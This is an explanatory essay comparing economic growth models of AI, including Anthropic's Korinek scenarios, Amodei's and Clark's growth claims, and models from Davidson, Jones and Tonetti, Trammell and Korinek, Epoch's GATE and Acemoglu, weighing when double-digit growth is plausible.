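Growth speeds up so much because the model uses S-shaped curves for both the share of tasks AI affects and the share of instances done with AI. These curves rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Korinek and colleagues set each curve's 2026 value, 2030 value and ceiling, which determine its values for the years in between.

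| Extreme scenario | Share of work done with AI | Gain per instance | TFP gain by Hulten's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| January 2027 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| January 2028 | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.027 |
| January 2029 | 17% | 0.70 | 0.071 |
| January 2030 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.144 |

Half of the productivity gain comes in the last year. The total gain is the product of the two shares and the gain per instance. All three are rising, so the total grows much faster than any of them alone. AI's share of the work has to double about every nine or ten months.

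This makes the scenario testable fairly soon. By January 2028, AI would be doing 7.5 percent of people's 2024 work in the extreme scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one, and 2.2 percent in the modest one. Anton Korinek, the paper's lead author, expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP figures will be less helpful at first, because an ordinary recession or boom could hide the difference.

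### Would the growth last?

The paper stops at 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots, which could matter much more after that. But its equations imply that growth would eventually slow. AI can do only cognitive work in this model, so it can never do more than 62.4 percent of people's work. Once it gets close to that limit, growth can come only from AI getting better at tasks it already does, and those tasks take up less and less of total spending.

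By a rough calculation, growth would stay above 10 percent until about 2034 if the extreme scenario's curves continued after 2030, displaced workers all found jobs, and capital kept growing fast enough. The assumption about capital is even harder to believe for those later years than it is for 2030.

Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, the model's GDP would level off at a little under six times what it would have been without AI, because people would still be doing all the physical work. That would be an enormous but one-time increase, and growth at the 2030 rate would use up what remained of it in about 11 years.

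### Who gets the money?

In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and GDP is about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase, and capital income is 81 percent higher.

In this scenario, outcomes differ greatly between workers. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as accounting, are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and there are 21.5 percent fewer of these jobs than in mid-2026. Wages in other occupations, such as electrical work, are 33.6 percent higher than without AI, because demand for physical work rises as the economy gets richer, and AI can't do that work.

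Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent overall and 17.9 percent among cognitive workers. These figures depend heavily on two labor-market assumptions. The first is that displaced office workers find it much harder than usual to switch occupations. In the extreme scenario, an hour of searching for a job in another occupation is about a quarter as effective as normal.

The second is that wages adjust slowly. If wages for cognitive work fell immediately to the level at which firms would keep everyone, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent. But those wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, so workers would lose income through lower pay instead of unemployment. GDP would be 36.6 percent higher than without AI, slightly more than in the main version, because more people would be working.

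The gains are large enough to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues estimate that payments worth about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has ever made payments on that scale in response to new technology.

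### Why research adds so little

Faster research contributes almost nothing to the 15 percent growth. In the extreme scenario, the model's measure of accumulated knowledge, called the stock of ideas, is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

In the model, research spending is the same share of GDP in any given year with or without AI, so if AI makes the economy a third larger, the research budget also becomes about a third larger. But new ideas are getting harder to find, so in the long run a 1 percent increase in research adds only about 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas. The extra research in the extreme scenario would eventually add about 10 percent to that stock, but this would take decades, and the model runs for only a few years.

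The authors call their estimate "likely a lower bound". In their model, better ideas make people more productive but don't help anyone build AI that can do more tasks. In reality, AI that speeds up AI research could lead to better AI, which would speed up research again. Other growth models include this feedback and can produce much faster growth.

The paper includes self-improving AI in its assumptions. Faster AI research would show up as a higher gain per instance, which the user of the model chooses. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. So AI research may be essential to the scenario even though the model's own research equation adds very little.

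The model also assumes that AI can help research only by increasing its budget. Amodei predicts a compressed century because he expects AI to do the research itself and choose better experiments. Anthropic separately estimates a three- to fourfold speedup in laboratory sciences, which would add far more than the model's 0.6 percent if discoveries reached the economy quickly. That might not happen by 2030, but the paper doesn't test it.

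### What the model leaves out

Some factors the model omits would slow growth. The model calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that all of it will be bought. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which can cause further job losses. With nearly one in eight workers unemployed, this could be a serious problem. The model also omits financial crises and political opposition to data centers or to AI itself.

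The model also leaves out factors that would make growth faster. Capable robots would remove the ceiling on the share of work AI can do, and would increase the gains even before AI would have reached it. Feedback from research would also speed growth, as would the demand created by building data centers. Growth could therefore exceed the extreme scenario, although that scenario would already be by far the fastest growth the United States has had in peacetime.

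Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Ben Moll and Benjamin Jones, commented on an early draft. Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to its summary of their comments, some thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

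Some reviewers also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink. If AI made legal advice much cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that the country needed more lawyers. The model largely excludes this possibility because it uses an elasticity of 0.5. When a task becomes 10 percent cheaper, its use rises by only about 5 percent, so employers need fewer people to do it. Korinek and colleagues say published estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one, so it is uncertain whether these occupations would shrink.

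### What the public expects

The researchers also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Morning Consult asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. The researchers put each person's answers into the model.

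The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI (10 percent in Anthropic's interactive version) and growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. A quarter of the results had growth of about 10 percent or more. These figures come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030, and nobody was asked to forecast GDP.

The answers also depend on how the question is phrased. Based on the list of tasks, people in cognitive occupations expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, they typically said 27 percent. In the model, the effect on GDP is roughly proportional to this share, so using 27 percent instead of 71 would cut the effect by more than half. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or they may know about difficulties that a list of tasks doesn't capture.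 Either way, the survey is weak evidence for 5 percent growth, let alone 15 percent.

### Clark's $44 trillion

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. GDP reaches $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $34.1 trillion in the modest one.

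The published paper doesn't forecast 15 percent growth, though Reuters described the number as a forecast from one of Anthropic's internal models. Clark said it depended on the technology continuing to improve, and admitted that it "sounds very outlandish". EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a stronger condition, that the figure applied under "singularity-like conditions".

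In the extreme scenario, AI makes US GDP in 2030 32 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. GDP that year is 49 percent above its 2024 level, but it would have grown almost 13 percent over those six years anyway. The Chinese news agency 财联社 therefore overstated AI's contribution when it reported, in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), that AI could raise US output by nearly 50 percent under certain conditions.

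Clark defended the figure by saying that AI is greatly speeding up scientific discovery. In his lecture, published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, he argues that a "singularity" has begun, by which he means that AI is making science move so fast that people struggle to keep up. He mentions progress in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also says that Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

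These are good reasons to expect faster science, but faster science adds little to GDP in the model's extreme scenario. AI raises GDP by about $10.9 trillion in that scenario, to $44.4 trillion. The larger stock of ideas accounts for roughly $0.2 trillion of the increase, and nearly all the rest comes from AI doing office work and from the capital needed for it. Clark told his audience that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions, but the model produces it with only slightly more new ideas than the economy would have produced without AI.

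Clark's view of adoption also fits the extreme scenario poorly. A month before the lecture, he said AI would become very capable but would enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). If AI were extremely capable but adopted at the substantial scenario's rate, GDP would fall well short of $44 trillion.

### How much does the model support Amodei?

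The model supports Amodei's claim that US growth could reach 10 to 15 percent around 2030. It is much stronger support than his calculation from AI revenue, because it shows how cost savings, automation and investment could add up to such a rate. But growth that fast would require firms to adopt AI extremely quickly and investment to reach a level that no country has come close to.

The extreme scenario also supports his prediction that fast growth and high unemployment could come together. Its 12 percent unemployment falls between the 10 percent he mentioned at Davos and the 20 percent in the scenario he described to Axios. Growth and unemployment are both high in this scenario because 90 percent of AI use replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them.

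The model gives much less support to "sustained" growth of 10 to 20 percent, the phrase Amodei used in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Growth exceeds 15 percent for one year in the model, and its equations imply that the boom would fade within several years as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over. For growth to stay that high, machines would also have to do most physical work, or AI would have to keep speeding up the research that improves it.

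## When do growth models produce double-digit or explosive growth?

In economic models, growth can stay at 10 percent or more mainly when machines take over nearly all work, including building more machines, or when AI takes over research and keeps speeding it up. Economists had explored both cases well before Anthropic published its model. Their results range from 2.5 percent growth in 2075 to growth without limit within six years. Much of the difference comes from how far they expect the remaining human work to hold back everything else.

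The current debate goes back to the 2021 report by Tom Davidson that Benjamin Jones reviewed. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Davidson argued that AI could restore it, because an economy can build AI workers out of its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that Davidson tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if AI becomes advanced enough. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against much confidence in that estimate.

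### Machines that build machines

Each year an economy invests part of its output in new machines and buildings, while some of the old ones wear out. The stock of capital therefore grows at

growth = saving rate ÷ (capital ÷ output) − depreciation

The term in brackets is the capital-output ratio, which is the capital stock divided by annual output. In the United States it is about 3.5. If people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital grows by about 2.1 percent a year (25 ÷ 3.5 − 5).

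The formula also holds for today's economy, but saving more doesn't raise growth for long. If people save 40 percent of their income instead of 25, the number of machines grows faster than the number of workers, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. The capital-output ratio rises until it reaches about 5.7, and growth returns to 2 percent.

This would change if machines could do all the work. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, so the capital-output ratio would stay constant however many machines people built. Saving 40 percent at a ratio of 3.5 would then give growth of 6.4 percent a year for as long as people kept saving that much. Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, A, times capital, K.

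With ordinary saving, though, full automation on its own does very little. The table keeps saving at 25 percent and depreciation at 5 percent.

| Capital-output ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.1 percent |
| 2.5 | 5 percent |
| 1.67 | 10 percent |
| 1.25 | 15 percent |
| 1.0 | 20 percent |
| 0.71 | 30 percent |

For the economy to grow 10 percent a year, either each dollar of capital must produce about twice as much as it does now, or people must save more than half of everything they produce.

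Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could lower the ratio that far because AI workers may be very cheap. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Matching that computing power costs about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. At that price, machines equivalent to the US labor force of 165 million would cost $2.5 trillion, a few percent of the country's capital stock. Firms could then afford far more workers for each factory and office, and would get more output from every dollar of capital.

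They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The limit is about $15,000 with a saving rate of 20 percent, which matches their estimate of the cost, and about $20,700 with a saving rate of 25 percent. They hold hardware prices constant, so the result doesn't depend on technology improving every year.

The estimate covers only computers and electricity, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. Many jobs also require a body. If every AI worker needed a $30,000 robot, the price Musk has suggested for Tesla's, the total cost per worker would be $45,000. By the same formula, people would have to save 43 percent of output for growth to pass 30 percent. Cheap intelligence is therefore enough for this result only if robots are also cheap or each one does the work of several people.

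### Why one model settles at 18 percent

Anton Korinek, the lead author of Anthropic's model, and Don Suh published an earlier model of full automation in 2024. Once machines can replace people completely, growth in their model settles at 18 percent a year. Latham-Proença (2026) explains this rate in *Catch-up growth after AI*. Korinek and Suh chose a capital-output ratio of 2 and depreciation of 10 percent, and people in the model invest 56 percent of output, so growth is 56 ÷ 2 − 10 = 18 percent. If people invested 25 percent of output instead, growth would be only 2.5 percent.

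The saving rate in the model comes from households' own choices. They weigh consumption now against consumption later, and the long-run growth rate is

growth = (output ÷ capital − impatience − depreciation) ÷ η

Impatience, the rate at which people discount the future, is 4 percent here, and η, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, is 2. If output is 50 percent of capital, growth is (50 − 4 − 10) ÷ 2 = 18 percent.

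People would have a strong reason to save that much, because capital would earn 40 percent a year after depreciation. A household that cut its consumption from 75 to 44 percent of output would be consuming more within about four years than one that didn't. But the growth rate is sensitive to η, a preference that economists can't measure precisely. Growth would be 9 percent if η were 4 and 36 percent if it were 1.

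Latham-Proença uses 18 percent growth as a benchmark for studying how poor countries might catch up, and says it isn't a forecast. In the exercise, growth in rich countries rises from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years. It reaches only 12.1 percent if machines eventually take over 75 percent of the work people do now, and 7.7 percent if they take over 50 percent.

### Better machines and scarce land

These calculations don't require machines to improve. If machines do improve, growth doesn't settle at a constant rate. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. The *Annual Review of Economics* published a revised version of their review in 2026.

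How soon growth reaches double digits depends heavily on how fast machines improve. In a fully automated economy with a capital-output ratio of 3.5, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, output growth would take almost 70 years to reach 10 percent if machines became 1 percent more productive every year, but only about seven years if they improved 5 percent a year.

Something in fixed supply could stop growth from rising forever. Trammell and Korinek use land as the example. If land earns a constant share of income and machines do everything else, growth eventually settles at

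growth = productivity growth ÷ land's share of income

They put the share of all natural resources at less than 5 percent. If the share were 5 percent and productivity grew 1 percent a year, about the rate research produces today, growth would settle at 20 percent a year. With a share of 10 percent, it would settle at 10 percent.

The final growth rate in this formula matches Amodei's figure, but the economy would approach it very slowly. Starting from today's capital-output ratio and the same saving rate, growth would take about a century to reach 10 percent, even with full automation from the first day. The match also depends on the assumed productivity growth, since 2 percent would give a final rate of 40 percent. The formula explains why scarce land might keep growth finite, but it gives no particular support to growth of 10 or 20 percent in the next few decades.

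A more unusual case would allow rapid growth while people still did much of the work. Suppose machines could build more machines without people, but making consumer goods still took both. If capital's share of income in the consumer goods industry were 40 percent and the number of machines grew 25 percent a year, consumption would grow 10 percent a year, and workers would keep their share of that industry's income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of exactly one.

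### Weak links

Most of the models above assume that machines eventually do every task. If some necessary tasks still need people, those tasks can limit growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well. Suppose those tasks account for a share s of spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which is less than one. If nothing else changes, output becomes

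(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times as large. They use an elasticity of 0.3 as their main case.

| Tasks done infinitely well | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid labor, 33 percent | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything, 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

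If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and machines do unlimited free work on 95 percent of the economy, output becomes only 3.6 times as large. The other 5 percent of tasks limit output, and people spend nearly all of their income on them. If the elasticity is one or more, output would be infinite even if machines did unlimited free work on only one task.

Jones and Tonetti have some good evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of income that American businesses pay for the use of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because computing became so cheap that its share shrank even as businesses used far more of it. An analysis of many earlier studies also puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, though two recent studies find values between 0.4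 and 0.7.

But the formula assumes that the rest of the economy carries on as before, so workers replaced by machines produce nothing. If AI does half of all paid labor infinitely well and the displaced workers all move into the other half, the labor there doubles. With the same elasticity of 0.3, output then rises by 48 percent instead of 19. If firms also expand the capital stock in line with output, the economy becomes 2.7 times as large.

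A gain of that size spread over ten years is 10 percent growth a year. That growth would end when the gain was complete, and the capital stock would have to grow to 2.7 times its size in the same decade. So a double-digit boom can still happen with weak links, but it is temporary unless machines keep taking over more of the remaining work.

### How fast would automation have to go?

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that automation can go on forever without growth ever speeding up. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and output grows at a steady rate. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, provided there is plenty of capital, the rate is

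growth = share of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year since 1950. With an elasticity of 0.3, that rate produces 2.4 percent growth, close to the historical record. Machines would have to take over more than 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year for 10 percent growth, and 14 percent for 20 percent growth. Even in computer manufacturing, one of the fastest-automating industries they study, the rate was 4.2 percent.

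Automation matters this much because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find that productivity has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in tasks machines already do than in tasks people do. Automating a task adds little at first, because firms switch when machines and people cost about the same. The gain comes over the following decades, as the machines improve. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its total factor productivity growth since then.

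These estimates depend on a measurement the economists call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the share of each task that machines did in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share for private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually proceeded half as fast, the 3.6-point gap nearly disappears. The history is suggestive, but only weak evidence for a forecast.

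Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth with a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business over the past 70 years. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

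In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even here the acceleration takes decades, because the remaining weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, hold back output. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people get better at what they do.

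The fast version is already too high, since it starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate. But its numbers come from a preliminary draft of March 2026 and have since risen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, describes a version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones allows for.

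### When research speeds itself up

Better technology pays for more research, and more research produces better technology. If AI can do the research, economists want to know whether this loop gets stronger or fades with each round. They usually describe research with an equation like

growth of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The number λ is usually less than one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is greater than zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

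If research effort rises permanently by 1 percent, technology eventually rises by r percent, where r is the ratio λ ÷ β. Bloom and colleagues' work on falling research productivity implies that r is about one-third for the US economy as a whole.

Suppose AI does all research, people still do the rest of the work, and r is one-third. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research. That research eventually improves technology by another third of a percent, which leads to a further ninth of a percent, and so on. Including the original 1 percent, the gains total 1.5 percent, so the feedback makes any improvement 50 percent larger but then fades. Trammell and Korinek conclude from this that automating research alone would not sustain rapid growth at this value of r.

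If machines also take over production, the loop is much stronger, because technology and capital both feed it. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output 1 percent directly. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again. If α is the exponent on capital, output eventually rises 1 ÷ (1 − α) percent. Growth accelerates without limit if

r ÷ (1 − α) > 1

which is the same as r + α > 1. The table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's slightly lower value for r, 0.32.

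| Exponent on capital | Rise in output from 1 percent better technology | Further rise in technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, today | 1.7 percent | 0.5 percent | The loop fades |
| 0.68 | 3.1 percent | 1 percent | Borderline |
| 0.95, machines do everything but supply land | 20 percent | 6.4 percent | Growth accelerates without limit |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the strongest arguments for explosive growth. It works even though ideas are getting harder to find, and even if doubling all the machines doesn't quite double output. The debate over research productivity therefore matters a lot until machines can do ordinary work, but much of it matters less after that.

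Research alone could still be enough if r were higher for the research AI does, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons to think it might be. Chip performance grew five times as fast as the workforce that sustained Moore's law, which implies that r is about 5 in the chip industry if its progress owed nothing to advances elsewhere. AI software has roughly doubled in efficiency each year, measured by the computing power needed for a given result, while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly, so r is above one. AI companies could also run many copies of their best automated researcher, whereas universities that expand have to hire less able researchers.

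Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers, and the number of virtual researchers the chips could run has been doubling every ten months. Even if the loop eventually faded, research could move very fast for several years. If those years produced machines that could do all other work, the boost would become permanent.

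Other standard growth theories limit how much AI can raise growth. If experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers can raise growth only up to some maximum, which nobody has measured. Competition could also slow growth. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit before a rival improves on it. If AI researchers made every product obsolete within weeks, fewer companies would pay for the research. In one model Trammell and Korinek describe, automating part of research lowers growth for this reason.

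### A singularity within six years?

The most explosive result comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which separates the economy into different kinds of research. In the model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

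In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that values in the equations reach infinity at a definite date. Weak links don't prevent it, as long as machines take over tasks quickly enough.

Software research isn't fully automated yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and predicts that they will automate most of AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Automating most of the research is very different from automating all of it, because choosing which experiments to run could limit progress once AI writes all the code.

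In a growth model with a singularity, output becomes infinite within a finite time. If output takes 16 years to double, then eight, then four, and so on, it doubles infinitely often within 32 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. He treats the predicted date of the singularity as a sign that the equations omit something that must become important before then.

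Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also shows that a singularity is harder to reach than the usual equations imply. Those equations assume that AI improves itself continuously, but in practice each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI must design, train and deploy a new system. If a round never takes less than three months, AI can go through at most four rounds a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite on a particular date, as a singularity requires, unless the time per round shrinks toward zero.

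Ord's point means that "within six years" is better read as the time by which the model stops working than as a forecast of output. It doesn't make fast growth unlikely, and an economy that grew 40 percent one year and 80 percent the next would be astonishing even if output never became infinite.

### What happens with partial automation?

Epoch AI built the GATE model to study the years before full automation. It includes the computing power needed to train and run AI, improvements in chips and software, and how much investors choose to spend. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's.

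Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and that explosive growth requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. They were surprised by how early growth accelerated. It does so because companies can add AI workers very quickly, which more than makes up for the shortage of human ones.

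In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles to the model: developers receive only part of the value of their research, investors aren't sure how much AI will ever be able to do, and workers who lose their jobs can't switch to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

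Much of this growth comes from investment on a scale nobody is planning. In the default run, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, 24 percent of its output. Two of the obstacles together lower that share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but admit that they can't fully explain the gap. Another explanation is that real investors know about difficulties the model leaves out, such as the time firms take to adopt new technology and the need for robots to do manual work.

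*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, compares two possible futures. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Across many simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions, the economy with agents grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

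The growth advantage of an economy with AI agents over one with only AI tools is 25 percentage points or more by 2045 where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, but much smaller otherwise. A steady 3.8-point advantage would make an economy about twice as large after 20 years, but Sytsma reports an average of 3.6 times, presumably because growth explodes in a few runs and pulls the average up. If the economy with only AI tools grew 2 percent a year, the typical economy with agents would grow less than 5 percent.

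In Sytsma's simulations, capable AI agents do not usually produce sustained growth of 10 percent. Whether they do depends mostly on how much computing power it takes to run one agent and what share of economic output is invested in computing.

### Does any model settle at 10 to 20 percent?

| Model | Highest growth | When | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | Above 30 percent | This century, a 30 percent chance given advanced AI | Capital replaces labor, and output pays for more ideas |
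| Erdil and Besiroglu | Above 30 percent | By 2100, about even odds | AI workers at about $15,000 each, with 20 percent saving |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 percent, sustained | After full automation | A capital-output ratio of 2 and 56 percent investment |
| Trammell and Korinek, improving machines | No limit | No date | Full automation and rising machine productivity |
| Trammell and Korinek, scarce land | 20 percent, with 1 percent productivity growth | Very long run | Land's 5 percent share of income |
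| Potlogea and Ho, GATE default | 23 percent, then above 30 percent | 2027 for the 23 percent | Enormous investment in AI |
| Potlogea and Ho, GATE with obstacles | 12 percent, then above 30 percent | When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, then nearly all | Less investment and no job switching |
| Sytsma | 25 points or more above an economy with AI tools only | 2045 | Agents make up 90 percent of researchers |
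| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | 19 percent | Very long run (only 2.5 percent by 2075) | Machines improve as they have since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 9.6 percent, then no limit | 2040, then before 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
| Davidson and colleagues | No limit | Within six years | Full automation of software research |

In most of the models where growth reaches 10 percent, it doesn't stay there. In GATE and in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case, growth passes through the range of 10 to 20 percent and keeps accelerating. If these models are right, 10 percent growth would last a few years, or perhaps a decade or two, before giving way to 30 percent or more. In Korinek and colleagues' model for Anthropic, growth instead reaches 15 percent for a year and would later fade as AI ran out of office work to take over.

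Of these models, only Korinek and Suh's settles in the executives' range soon after full automation, because in it machines stop improving and people save more than half of their income. With their other assumptions unchanged, growth is between 10 and 20 percent only when the capital-output ratio is between about 1.9 and 2.9. At today's American ratio of 3.5, growth would be about 7 percent, and at a ratio of 1, 43 percent. Korinek and Suh chose a reasonable ratio, but nobody knows what it would be in an economy full of robots and data centers.

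Jones and Tonetti's version based on past trends also ends up in the range, at 19 percent, though only in the very distant future. In that case the long-run rate is

growth = population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the feedback from ideas and automation. They set population growth at 1 percent and estimate Φ at 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9 percent, and if it were 0.97, at 32 percent. At 1 or above, it would have no limit. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give zero. A result this fragile can't explain why growth should be 19 percent instead of some other number.

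The models therefore give good reasons to take growth above 10 percent seriously if machines can do nearly all work, including physical work, but much weaker reasons to expect Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent in particular. Growth in that range requires automation broad enough that the remaining tasks don't hold growth back, and also something that keeps growth from rising further. Amodei hasn't said what that would be. In these models it could be scarce land, limited saving, research that has to proceed one step at a time, or machines that stop improving, but each of these could just as easily limit growth to 5 percent or let it reach 40 percent.

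## Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

Economists who expect AI to add little to growth usually give one of two reasons. Some think AI will do only a small part of the economy's work over the next decade. Others accept that AI will be able to do much of it, but expect firms, consumers and physical limits to delay the economic effect. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known estimate based on the first reason. Moll and Imas make the second argument.

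### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Anthropic's model, and multiplied four numbers. By his estimates, AI could affect tasks that produce 20 percent of GDP, and 23 percent of those tasks would be worth automating. AI would cut labor costs in the automated tasks by 27 percent, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of the value those tasks produce.

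0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest, but by no more than about 1.5 percent in ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both papers with Anthropic's model, which defines some inputs slightly differently.

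| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic's extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences compound when the inputs are multiplied together. Even so, they estimate that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

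In both their estimate and Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI ends up doing about 30 percent of the work. Growth reaches 15 percent in the Anthropic scenario because AI saves more on each task, firms build far more capital, and the change happens much faster. If the scenario's 32 percent gain in GDP took ten years, growth would average 4.9 percent a year.

### Which of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date?

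The 27 percent cost saving is the average from two experiments with early chatbots. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent. In the other, an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve 14 percent more problems an hour. AI helped a person do the work in both experiments, but AI agents now do some tasks from start to finish, including most of the coding at AI companies, and can save much more.

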